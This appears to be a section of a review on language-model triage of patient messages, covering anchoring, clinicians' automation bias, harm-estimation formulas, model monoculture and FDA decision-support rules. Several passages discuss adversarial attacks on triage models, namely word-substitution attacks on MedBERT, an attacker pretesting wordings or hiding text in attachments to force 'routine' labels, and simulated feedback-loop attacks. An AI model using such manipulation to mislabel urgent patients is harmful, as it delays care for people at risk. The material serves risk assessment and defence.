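*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in recorded conversations between nurses and patients. What patients said after the chief complaint, the opening statement of what is wrong, did not improve the models' performance. If the same holds for written requests, a patient who writes about gardening before mentioning a tight chest may get a different label from one who mentions the chest first.

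### Agreement with a clinician and what happened to the patient

A model can agree closely with triage staff by repeating their mistakes. Lee and colleagues asked emergency physicians to re-triage 50 of the Korean cases without seeing the nurses' labels. The physicians disagreed with the nurses on four, and each time the nurse had set the urgency too low. The study's main results still used the nurses' labels, so a model that rated such patients correctly was scored as wrong.

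Wong and Wong looked at what happened to patients after triage. Of 226 patients with follow-up, 130 had a serious course by a published standard. The triage system with access to guidelines and past cases had flagged 124 of them (95.4%), compared with 117 (90.0%) for the nurses who saw them on arrival. Without that reference material, the same language model did slightly worse than the nurses on an index of weighted harm (20.3 against 19.5 per 100 patients, where lower is better). The system with reference material led the nurses by only seven patients, all at one hospital, and nobody acted on its answers.

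Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. If a nurse rushes a patient to treatment and the patient recovers quickly, the record may make the case look mild and the nurse overcautious. Some outcomes also depend on the triage advice. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, judged 98,946 English urgent-care calls by whether the patient went to an emergency department or entered hospital within 24 hours. Some callers presumably went because the service told them to, which makes the advice look right even when the visit was unnecessary. To judge whether the triage was right, a clinician has to read at least the cases in which the label and the outcome disagree.

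### What members of the public do with the advice

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. The participant chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw the advice and chose again. The table gives the share of correct choices before and after the advice.

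| Cases | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor, not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT did not help overall, but this result combines an apparent gain on emergencies with a loss on self-care cases, where even more people decided to see a doctor. The emergency percentages are consistent with only 22 participants in each group, so the gain could be due to chance. A larger trial might find that ChatGPT makes people safer but also increases the workload of doctors' surgeries.

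Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so people using it did a little worse than the app. Many kept their first answer whatever the advice. Kopka and colleagues also report how often participants followed right and wrong advice, but those figures are inconsistent. They count 170 people in the Ada group who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, although only about 141 in that group started with a wrong answer.

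The researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the result. The trial therefore tested whether people follow advice, but not whether they can describe an illness well enough to get good advice. In separate interviews, 24 people used the tools directly. One was fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Others in that position said they would go to a doctor quickly.

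The illness was also someone else's, and the ChatGPT answers date from early 2024. Evidence about people's own care is scarce. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, research on whether people follow health chatbots' advice has mostly recorded what they intend to do.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Services often rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the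 cases.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. That difference is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups saw error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

Clinicians may follow an AI's wrong advice even after seeing that it is often wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 cases, each with an AI recommendation. The recommendation was wrong in 11 cases, and participants learned after every case whether it had been right. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they trusted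 them about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale. Nobody answered the cases without advice, so some participants might have made the same mistakes on their own.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided that problem by recording each physician's own answer first. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers with links to its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

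The harm was concentrated in cases where the wrong advice looked well supported. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's sources seemed to support its advice, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result still suggests a problem for the chest message. The patient's "no rush" and mention of gardening could lead the model to label it "routine", and a GP who checks the text for confirmation will find the same two reassurances.

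Few of these experiments involve triage. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of mental health crisis calls and choose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, neither group's choices showed a detectable bias by race or religion. The researchers then trained a language model to recommend the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When clinicians saw its recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned.

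Other participants saw the same model's output as a flag for risk of violence, with no instruction about whom to call, and the bias was no longer detectable. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own judgement, and clinicians did follow the biased model's flags much less than its direct recommendations. But for African-American men, the 95% confidence interval with flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so an effect as large as the original 1.54 remains possible. A supplier that prefers "possible cardiac symptoms" to "book within two weeks" has some evidence for that choice but would need to test its own screen.

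Experience appears to reduce the tendency to follow wrong AI advice, but not to eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment used images rather than clinical text, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 15 of 23 professionals followed a tool's wrong advice to discharge one patient, and 11 of 23 followed its wrong advice on another.

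Warnings next to the advice may reduce the effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can only help if the other models detect the mistake. If a patient understates their symptoms, all three might miss it, and a green light would then make the wrong label more convincing.

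### Triage tools in routine use

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies in which real primary care patients used a triage tool. Their search covered January 2015 to November 2025 and found four studies. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a machine learning classifier or generative model qualified, although such tools were already in use.

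Even for the rule-based tools, the safety figures need careful reading. Liu and colleagues' Finnish study classed 97.6% of 877 assessments as safe, although 17.2% gave a lower urgency than the nurse did, because a lower rating counted as safe unless it turned an urgent case into a non-urgent one. In Chan and colleagues' Canadian study, the tool recognised all ten emergencies in primary care, but with only ten patients the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Verzantvoort and colleagues recruited 4,456 users of a Dutch app but compared its advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

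Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the four studies and got a safe-triage rate of 90.8%, with a confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%, which is too wide to justify approving a product. None of the four studies assessed adverse events or checked whether accuracy differed by age, sex, ethnicity or income. The University of Manchester's trial of the PATCHS add-on covers a kind of free-text tool on which the review found no earlier research.

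Interviews suggest that some clinicians pay little attention to a triage tool's conclusions. Swedish primary care staff in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* often only glanced at the report from their triage application. Those who read it mostly wanted the patient's own description, and they found the list of possible diagnoses overwhelming or irrelevant. Relying on the patient's description protects against a wrong diagnosis by the tool more than against a wrong place in the queue, because a doctor who reads the description while preparing for the consultation may do so days too late.

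*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the physicians' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than guessing. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but a classifier might not detect a physician occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion. The specialists also met their patients, whereas someone sorting an inbox has only the message.

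### Whether anyone has traced harm to wording

None of these studies traces an injury or death to the way a patient worded a message or to an attack on a triage system. This is only slightly reassuring, because most of the experiments used written cases in which nobody could be harmed, Nedos and colleagues did not follow up their patients, and the four primary care studies did not look for adverse events.

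Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose the model labels the patient's message about chest symptoms "routine" on Friday, and the patient has a heart attack on Saturday. The hospital will record the heart attack, but its staff may never learn that the patient had used an online form. If the practice investigates, it will find that the message ends "No rush, whenever someone's free" and may reasonably conclude that the patient played down the symptoms. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the software missed the facts in the message.

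To show that the wording mattered, an investigator would have to run the message several times with and without "no rush", using the same model version and prompt. If the supplier has updated the product since Friday and kept no copy of the old version, the test cannot be run. A clear result would show only that the phrase changed the label, and the investigator would still have to show that an "urgent" label would have brought help in time.

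A single practice is also unlikely to notice a pattern. At about six urgent requests a month, a wording fault that affects one in twenty of them would appear roughly once every three months, usually without lasting harm. To find one, somebody would have to pool reports from many practices and know which product and version each was using. GPs would never report many of the errors, because one who spots the mistake may just call the patient in, and one who agreed with the wrong label has no reason to suspect the software.

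An attack could be even harder to recognise, because altered text may look like something the patient typed. Investigators would need both the message the patient sent and the exact text the model received, including anything hidden in an attachment. A coroner could record a resulting death as a delayed diagnosis, with nothing in the file to show that software was involved.

Unlike a single practice, a national investigator can compare hospitals. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's patient safety investigator, HSSIB, mentions its new investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. This software listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. It does not triage patients, but if it drops a "not" from a note and the error passes into a referral letter, a triage program may sort the patient based on something neither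 the patient nor the doctor said.

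## From a wrong label to a harmed patient

Nobody has traced an injury to the wording of a patient's message, so a hospital that wants to know how many patients a wording fault might harm has to estimate each contributing factor and combine the estimates.

### The chain and its formula

A patient with an urgent condition writes in a way that the model handles badly, and the model gives the message too low a label. No safeguard catches the mistake, the patient waits too long, and the delay does serious harm. If any one of these steps fails to happen, the wrong label hurts nobody. Multiplying the number of messages by the chance of each step gives the expected number of harms:

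> expected harms = N × u × [(1 − q) × m0 + q × m1] × (1 − d) × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | messages in a year | 100,000 |
| u | share of messages that are urgent | 1% |
| q | share of urgent messages in difficult wording | 20% |
| m0 | miss rate on ordinary wording | 5% |
| m1 | miss rate on difficult wording | 15% |
| d | chance that a safeguard catches a miss | 80% |
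| h | chance that the delay causes serious harm | 10% |

All seven values are invented. They give 1,000 urgent messages a year, 800 in ordinary wording and 200 in difficult wording. The model misses 40 of the 800 and 30 of the 200, or 70 in total. Safeguards catch 56 of these misses. One in ten of the remaining 14 delays causes serious harm, so the expected number of serious harms is 1.4 a year. If the model handled difficult wording as well as ordinary wording, it would miss 50 messages, and the expected number would fall to 1.0.

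Suppose the reviewers come to trust the label and catch only half of the misses. The 70 misses then lead to 3.5 harms a year. The loss of vigilance adds 2.1 harms a year, while fixing the wording fault would have prevented 0.4. A practice with these numbers should worry more about how well reviewers check the routine queue than about how the model handles wording.

Plausible values of u (0.5% to 2%), d (50% to 90%) and h (2% to 20%) give results from 0.07 to 14 harms a year. The formula is therefore better for comparing remedies, and for finding which input nobody has measured, than for predicting the number of injuries.

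The inputs also affect one another. Pulse quotes a government spokesperson who expects practices to tell patients with urgent problems to phone or come in. If that works, u falls. But the patients who do so will mostly be those who know their problem is urgent. The patient with the tight chest thinks there is no rush and will still use the form, so q rises among the urgent messages that remain.

### What a delay does to a patient

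The value of h depends heavily on how long a wrong label makes the patient wait. At the hospital that Wong and Wong studied, urgent patients typically waited about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about 240, so a wrong label could delay an urgent patient by about three and a half hours. At a GP practice on a Friday evening, the delay could be more than two days.

The harm from a wrong label also depends on what is wrong with the patient, which the label does not show. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. A model puts the chance of acid reflux at 52%, muscle pain at 18%, a blocked or narrowed heart artery at 18%, a clot in the lung at 8% and a tear in the aorta at 4%. The chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 0.1% for each of the two harmless causes and 15%, 10% and 50%, respectively, for the three serious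 ones. The patient's overall risk is the average of these 30-day risks, weighted by how likely each cause is.

Of 1,000 such patients, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest within the month, a risk of 5.6%: 27 with a heart-artery problem, 20 with a tear, 8 with a clot and fewer than one with reflux or muscle pain.

If software passes on only the most likely diagnosis, "reflux", the next person is left to assume a risk of 0.1%. The label may well be right, but the assumed risk can still be more than fifty times too low. Humpherys and Jones add that patients a model labels as having reflux can die more often than patients who actually have it, because the labelled group includes patients with missed tears. For the same reason, a hospital can't estimate the danger in its routine queue from what usually happens to patients with routine problems.

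The weighted average holds only if the software does not change patients' care, because the risks of 15%, 10% and 50% describe patients who receive usual care. This matters for h because a patient whom the software leaves waiting until Monday gets different care. The formula needs the extra risk that the delay adds, which hospital records rarely show directly because clinicians usually treat patients with an obvious heart problem quickly.

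### When the reviewer misses the same patients as the model

If a hospital's clinicians are right about 90% of the time, setting d to 90% would be too generous, because the cases the model gets wrong are often hard for people too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, in which clinicians judge each case before seeing the model's answer. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both are wrong in 15.

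The clinicians are right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so d is 80%. In the earlier example of 70 misses, a hospital that used 90.5% for d would expect 0.7 harms a year instead of 1.4. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from software engineering, where 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than expected by chance.

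Difficult wording could make the overlap worse, since "no rush" and the mention of gardening may lead the GP as well as the model to underrate the urgency. If reviewers catch 80% of the misses on ordinary wording but only 50% of those on difficult wording, the example gives 2.3 harms a year. Fixing the wording fault would then prevent 1.0 harm a year instead of 0.4, a difference that an average value of d would not show.

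It takes many cases to measure how often a clinician and a model make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases. The audit also measures the errors of clinicians who have not seen the model's label, whereas several experiments have found that seeing wrong advice makes clinicians more likely to make the same mistake.

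The software could instead send a message to a clinician whenever the model is unsure. *ELICITED* (2026) looked at severe under-triage, where a model gives one of the two lowest emergency levels to a patient recorded at one of the two highest. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, but some other models were not. Whether this safeguard increases d therefore depends on the model.

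### Why an attack success rate cannot stand in for m1

TextFooler, the word-substitution search, changed MedBERT's answer on 85.4% of the lung-disease texts that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. This attack success rate is the chance that a program can find some wording that the classifier mislabels. It can't be used for m1, which is the chance that a patient who writes in a difficult way gets too low a label, so the resulting estimates of 211 misses and 4.2 harms a year would be meaningless.

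The attack success rate can be much higher than the chance that a patient's own wording causes a miss. Suppose that one in 1,000 plausible rewordings of an urgent message changes the label to "routine". A patient who happens to use one of the plausible rewordings at random has a 0.1% chance of a miss. A program that tries 3,000 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that changes the label (1 − 0.999^3000). A guided search would need fewer tries, so the attack success rate would be at least 95%.

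*LPDS* (2026) describes a guided search that altered school maths problems without changing their logic and kept the hardest versions. Within six rounds, a small Llama model's typical accuracy on those versions had fallen to 0%. Because the search selected for difficulty, this figure does not measure the model's accuracy on ordinary textbook problems.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the quantity that does belong in the formula:

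> failure probability = chance that the classifier is wrong on a text drawn at random from a stated distribution of variations

Somebody has to state the distribution, and for triage it should be the way that urgent patients actually write. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) explains that a successful attack proves that at least one failing input exists, whereas accuracy on a random sample from that distribution estimates a probability, with an error that statisticians can bound. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to this approach, discusses its use as evidence in safety assurance. The rewording experiments with physicians come closer to m1 than TextFooler does, but their changes in tone did not come from patients.

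Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios, many with deliberate distortions, and treated the lowest score and the spread of scores as the main signs of clinical risk. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero at least once. They are right that an average can hide a dangerous failure, and a clinician should look at every zero. But the lowest score can fall but not rise as testers add scenarios, so the more thoroughly tested of two equal models will tend to look worse. It also doesn't measure how many patients resemble the scenario that failed.

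### Attackers and patients who exaggerate

An attacker controls q by picking the patient, testing wordings in advance and using one that works. For that message, q is 100% and the miss rate is the success rate of the attacker's search. If that rate is 85% and d and h keep their values from the example, the chance of serious harm to the targeted patient is 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.7%. The yearly total depends on how many messages the attacker can reach and wants to alter, which cannot be estimated from a sample of past messages.

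The US medical device regulator, the FDA, takes this view in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance. It says manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling, and asks them to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. For a triage tool, that means working out who can change a message between the patient and the model, and what they would need in order to do it.

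Patients who exaggerate are easier to count, but their number changes over time. If patients learn that a certain phrase gets a quick call back, more of them will use it, and a count based on last year's messages will be too low. A trick that works at one practice will also work at every other practice using the same software. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this objection to shared algorithms, mainly in hiring. They do not find it compelling, because a single algorithm can also give people too little control over their results, which is the opposite complaint.

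### What over-triage does to the urgent queue

Exaggerated messages and ordinary false alarms both land in the urgent queue, and the formula has no term for them. Suppose that one clinician can deal with 12 urgent messages an hour and that they arrive at random. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait:

> average wait in hours = arrivals per hour ÷ [capacity × (capacity − arrivals per hour)]

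With six arrivals an hour, the average wait is 5 minutes. Three extra false alarms an hour raise it to 15 minutes, and five raise it to 55. The model labelled the patients who suffer from the longer wait correctly, so a test of its misses would not count them.

Suppliers can usually lower one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model* tested this trade-off on Norwegian records of injured patients. At one setting, the model could have cut under-triage from 56% to 5%, but over-triage would have risen from 30.6% to 61%. A more moderate setting gave 16.8% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Which setting is safer depends on whether the hospitals could absorb the extra patients.

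Choosing between such settings means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one sick patient. Wong and Wong made that decision explicit in their index of weighted harm, which counts 5 points for labelling a patient from the sickest group non-urgent, 2 for doing so to a patient from the next group, and 1 for rating a mildly ill patient too urgent. The nurses made 13 errors worth 2 points and 18 worth 1, for a total of 44. The language model without reference material made 8 and 30, for a total of 46. It missed fewer sick patients than the nurses but scored slightly worse because it raised more false alarms. It would have scored better than the nurses if the middle weight had been above 2.4. The weight of 5 did not affect either total, because neither the nurses nor the model labelled any of the 13 sickest patients non-urgent.

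### One model at many sites

If 50 practices share one model, the formula gives the same expected number of harms as if they used 50 different models with the same miss rates. But sharing a model changes who is harmed and whether they get a second chance. If a practice's form wrongly labels a patient "routine", the patient may try another service. If that service runs the same model, it will probably make the same mistake, so it doesn't provide the safeguard it seemed to. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the general theory, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each organisation alone, but its correlated failures can leave people worse off overall.

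Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope, because their systems can fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Baidu. On one set of customer reviews, three systems had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. All three failed on 6.5% of the reviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if their errors were independent. When Amazon's system later improved on this set, it corrected 303 mistakes, none of them on reviews that both of the other systems had also got wrong.

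Language models show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also weaken the use of one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

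Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that such findings depend on what one assumes independence looks like. Some questions are harder than others, and any two competent judges will both tend to fail on them. The reason for a shared failure matters more for the remedy than for the patient. A model with different training might catch the chest message if three models miss it because they all give too much weight to "no rush". But if they miss a message because the patient left out the main symptom, adding another model won't help, and somebody has to ask the patient a question.

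Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the harm of a single algorithm. In hiring, the number of jobs is fixed, so about the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use. This argument applies less well to triage, because missing one heart attack does not make the model catch another. They also accept that with a fixed pass mark, more people would pass somewhere if the algorithms differed. A triage threshold is much like a pass mark. Their point that faults may be easier to find when every result comes from the same algorithm does apply to triage. Fifty practices using one product could pool their reports and get one correction, although a bad update would also reach all fifty at once.

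A shared model is unlikely to miss people at random. In the worked example, suppose the patients belong to two groups that are equally likely to be ill but write differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Urgent messages | 800 | 200 |
| Urgent messages in difficult wording | 10% | 60% |
| Misses | 48 | 22 |
| Miss rate | 6% | 11% |

The totals are the same as before, 70 misses and 1.4 harms, but Group B sends a fifth of the messages and has nearly a third of the misses. If Group B's practices are also short of staff and catch only half of the misses, its expected harms rise from 0.44 to 1.1, more than the 0.96 in the other group, which sends four times as many messages. m0 and m1 may also differ between the groups. Feier and colleagues report 10–20% more error on questions about fairness after changing the patient's demographic details.

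### How many urgent cases it takes to show that misses are rare

A supplier may report that its model missed no urgent cases in testing. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n urgent cases without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time solves

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests in six months. The true rate could still be as high as 3%. For Wong and Wong's 13 sickest patients, the rule gives a bound of 23%, compared with an exact figure of 21%, because the shortcut overstates the bound for small samples.

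To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases, a supplier therefore needs to test it on about 300 urgent cases with no misses. If the model misses one, the supplier needs about 474. If 1% of messages are urgent, finding 300 urgent cases takes about 30,000 unselected messages, which is two and a half years of clinical submissions at an average English practice. If only 0.6% are urgent, it takes about 50,000 messages.

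*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects before they apply the rule. In triage, looking thoroughly takes most of the effort. A clinician has to read all 30,000 messages, or at least a large random sample of those labelled "routine", because the missed urgent messages are among them and nothing marks them. A supplier can save effort by collecting known urgent cases from past records, but those include only the cases that somebody eventually recognised.

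Each claim also needs its own 300 cases. If a fifth of urgent messages use difficult wording, a supplier needs 1,500 urgent cases, or 150,000 unselected messages, to make the same claim about difficult wording alone. The cases must also come from separate patients, because sixteen versions of one asthma vignette provide much less evidence than sixteen people with asthma. Showing directly that serious harm is rarer than the example's 1.4 per 100,000 messages would take about 214,000 messages, with every patient followed up and nobody harmed.

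### Published attempts to model harm

Because real harms are hard to count, several teams have asked clinicians or models to rate the harm an AI system's advice could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) did this for advice on real consultations and found that most of the potential harm came from omissions, such as a test the model failed to recommend. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) rated AI decisions at successive points in a patient's care, judging each by the evidence available then. It classed a decision as potentially unsafe if following it could credibly cause a delay, a complication or worse.

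Ratings like these can flag a dangerous step even when the final diagnosis is right. They do not estimate harms, because they assume somebody follows the advice. In the formula, they set d to zero and replace h with a judgement that harm is credible.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a trial with real patients in Kenyan clinics. It extrapolates its measured error rates to 400,000 visits a year, which gives an estimate of errors, not injuries. Over ten weeks, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven from visits with the AI tool and five from visits without it. Reviewers concluded that the tool had not actively caused harm in any of them, and that in three cases its warnings might have averted or reduced harm if clinicians had seen or heeded them. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and staff could report only the problems they noticed.

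Simulations can cover rare events, but researchers have to supply the inputs. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) passed 1,000 synthetic patients through five linked AI tools for tasks such as scheduling and referrals. It took its triage error rate of 28% from earlier research. When each tool only passed its output to the next, the total error was roughly the sum of the tools' individual errors. When referrals fed back into scheduling, the total was 2.2 times that sum.

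*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) attacked the same simulated system. A change of 1% repeated over 100 cycles of feedback produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift. A single change of 10% without feedback produced 0.39. In another scenario, corrupted training data led to under-triage of 11.7%. The paper's warning about small, persistent changes is reasonable, but anything that grows by 1% a hundred times ends up 2.7 times as large, so the assumed loop may account for much of the result. Both simulations ran each scenario 100 times, which reduces the effect of chance but would not correct a wrong assumption about how practices work.

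A later paper in the series, *The Ontological Attack Surface*, checked part of the argument against 275 real hospital admissions and found that coded records drift from patients' actual conditions. To estimate how much harm this drift causes, someone would still have to measure how often staff notice it and what happens to patients when they do not.

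## What the United States asks for

A supplier in the United States may never have to show a regulator how often its triage tool misses urgent patients. The FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that category.

### Which decision support the law exempts

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

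1. **Input:** it does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** it lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

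Text triage usually meets the input and information criteria. A patient's symptoms are medical information. A single blood pressure reading taken on arrival is not a pattern, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings are. Most of the argument is about the other two criteria.

In 2022 the FDA read the recommendation criterion as requiring a list of options, so a tool that gave a single answer was a device. The agency now exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, treats such software as exempt. Another firm, Covington, points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, and the guidance supports this. For a supplier, discretion is less secure than an exemption because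 the FDA can withdraw it without a change in the law.

The FDA does not explain how to decide that only one option is appropriate. This is a problem for triage because clinicians often disagree about urgency, as Roberts's rheumatologists did. A supplier might avoid the problem by showing a ranked list, such as "same day" followed by "within a week", because the FDA accepts prioritised lists of options. But the model would be just as sensitive to wording, and the practice would still have to choose one place in its queue for the message.

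In its examples, the FDA treats software for slow problems differently from software for urgent ones. It would exercise discretion over software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but it would regulate the same function for acute back pain after an injury. It makes a similar distinction between predicting a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events and predicting an event in the next 24 hours.

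Until 2026, software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion. The FDA has moved this rule to the independent-review criterion, reasoning that a professional in a hurry probably won't have time to check the basis for the advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Cooley objects that the FDA's only source for automation bias is a 2004 aerospace paper, but newer experiments with clinicians support the general worry about over-reliance.

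The move has little practical effect. Time-critical software is still a device, and as Covington notes, the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The move was also incomplete in the version of 6 January 2026, where a commentary in the National Law Review found at least one passage that still tied time-critical use to the recommendation criterion. The FDA (2026) issued the current version on 29 January, with what the agency calls a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions on pages 13 and 14.

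The guidance contains no new policy on tools for patients, and Covington also describes it as silent on them. However, the FDA does write in it that functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Their treatment depends on older policies, under which the agency does not actively regulate some symptom checkers. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included a revised draft of the main one, the policy on device software functions.

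### Three invented products

The table applies the criteria to three imaginary tools.

| | Nurse's emergency triage aid | Sorter of patient messages | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Reads the triage note and one set of vital signs, then suggests one of five levels | Labels portal messages "same day" or "routine" for clinic staff | Tells patients where to seek care and how soon |
| Input and information | Met | Met | Met |
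| Recommendation | Doubtful, because it gives one answer | Depends on who receives the label and whether another label would be reasonable | Not met, because the user is a patient |
| Independent review | Not met, because the decision is time-critical | Unclear | Not met, because no professional is involved |
| Likely status | Device | Device if meant to catch emergencies, otherwise unclear | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |

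The emergency aid is the easiest to classify. Nurses count as health care professionals, but they have to set a triage level within minutes. The FDA's examples of devices include a stroke triage program that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. It works from a radiologist's reported findings and other recorded information, so using text instead of images does not exempt it.

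How the FDA treats the message sorter depends largely on who the supplier says will use it. The FDA defines a professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body. This includes registered nurses but normally not receptionists. Medical assistants, who often read these messages first, may or may not qualify.

Whether the FDA regulates a sorter also depends on its purpose. The FDA regulates software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. A sorter sold to pick out possible heart attacks closely resembles such software. A supplier that sells it only for organising routine complaints has a better argument for exemption, but a message describing a possible heart attack can still arrive among those complaints.

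The independent-review criterion is also poorly suited to a queue. A nurse can check the reasons for a label only after opening the message, and by then a wrong "routine" label has already delayed the response. The FDA's account of automation bias does include this kind of error, in which somebody fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

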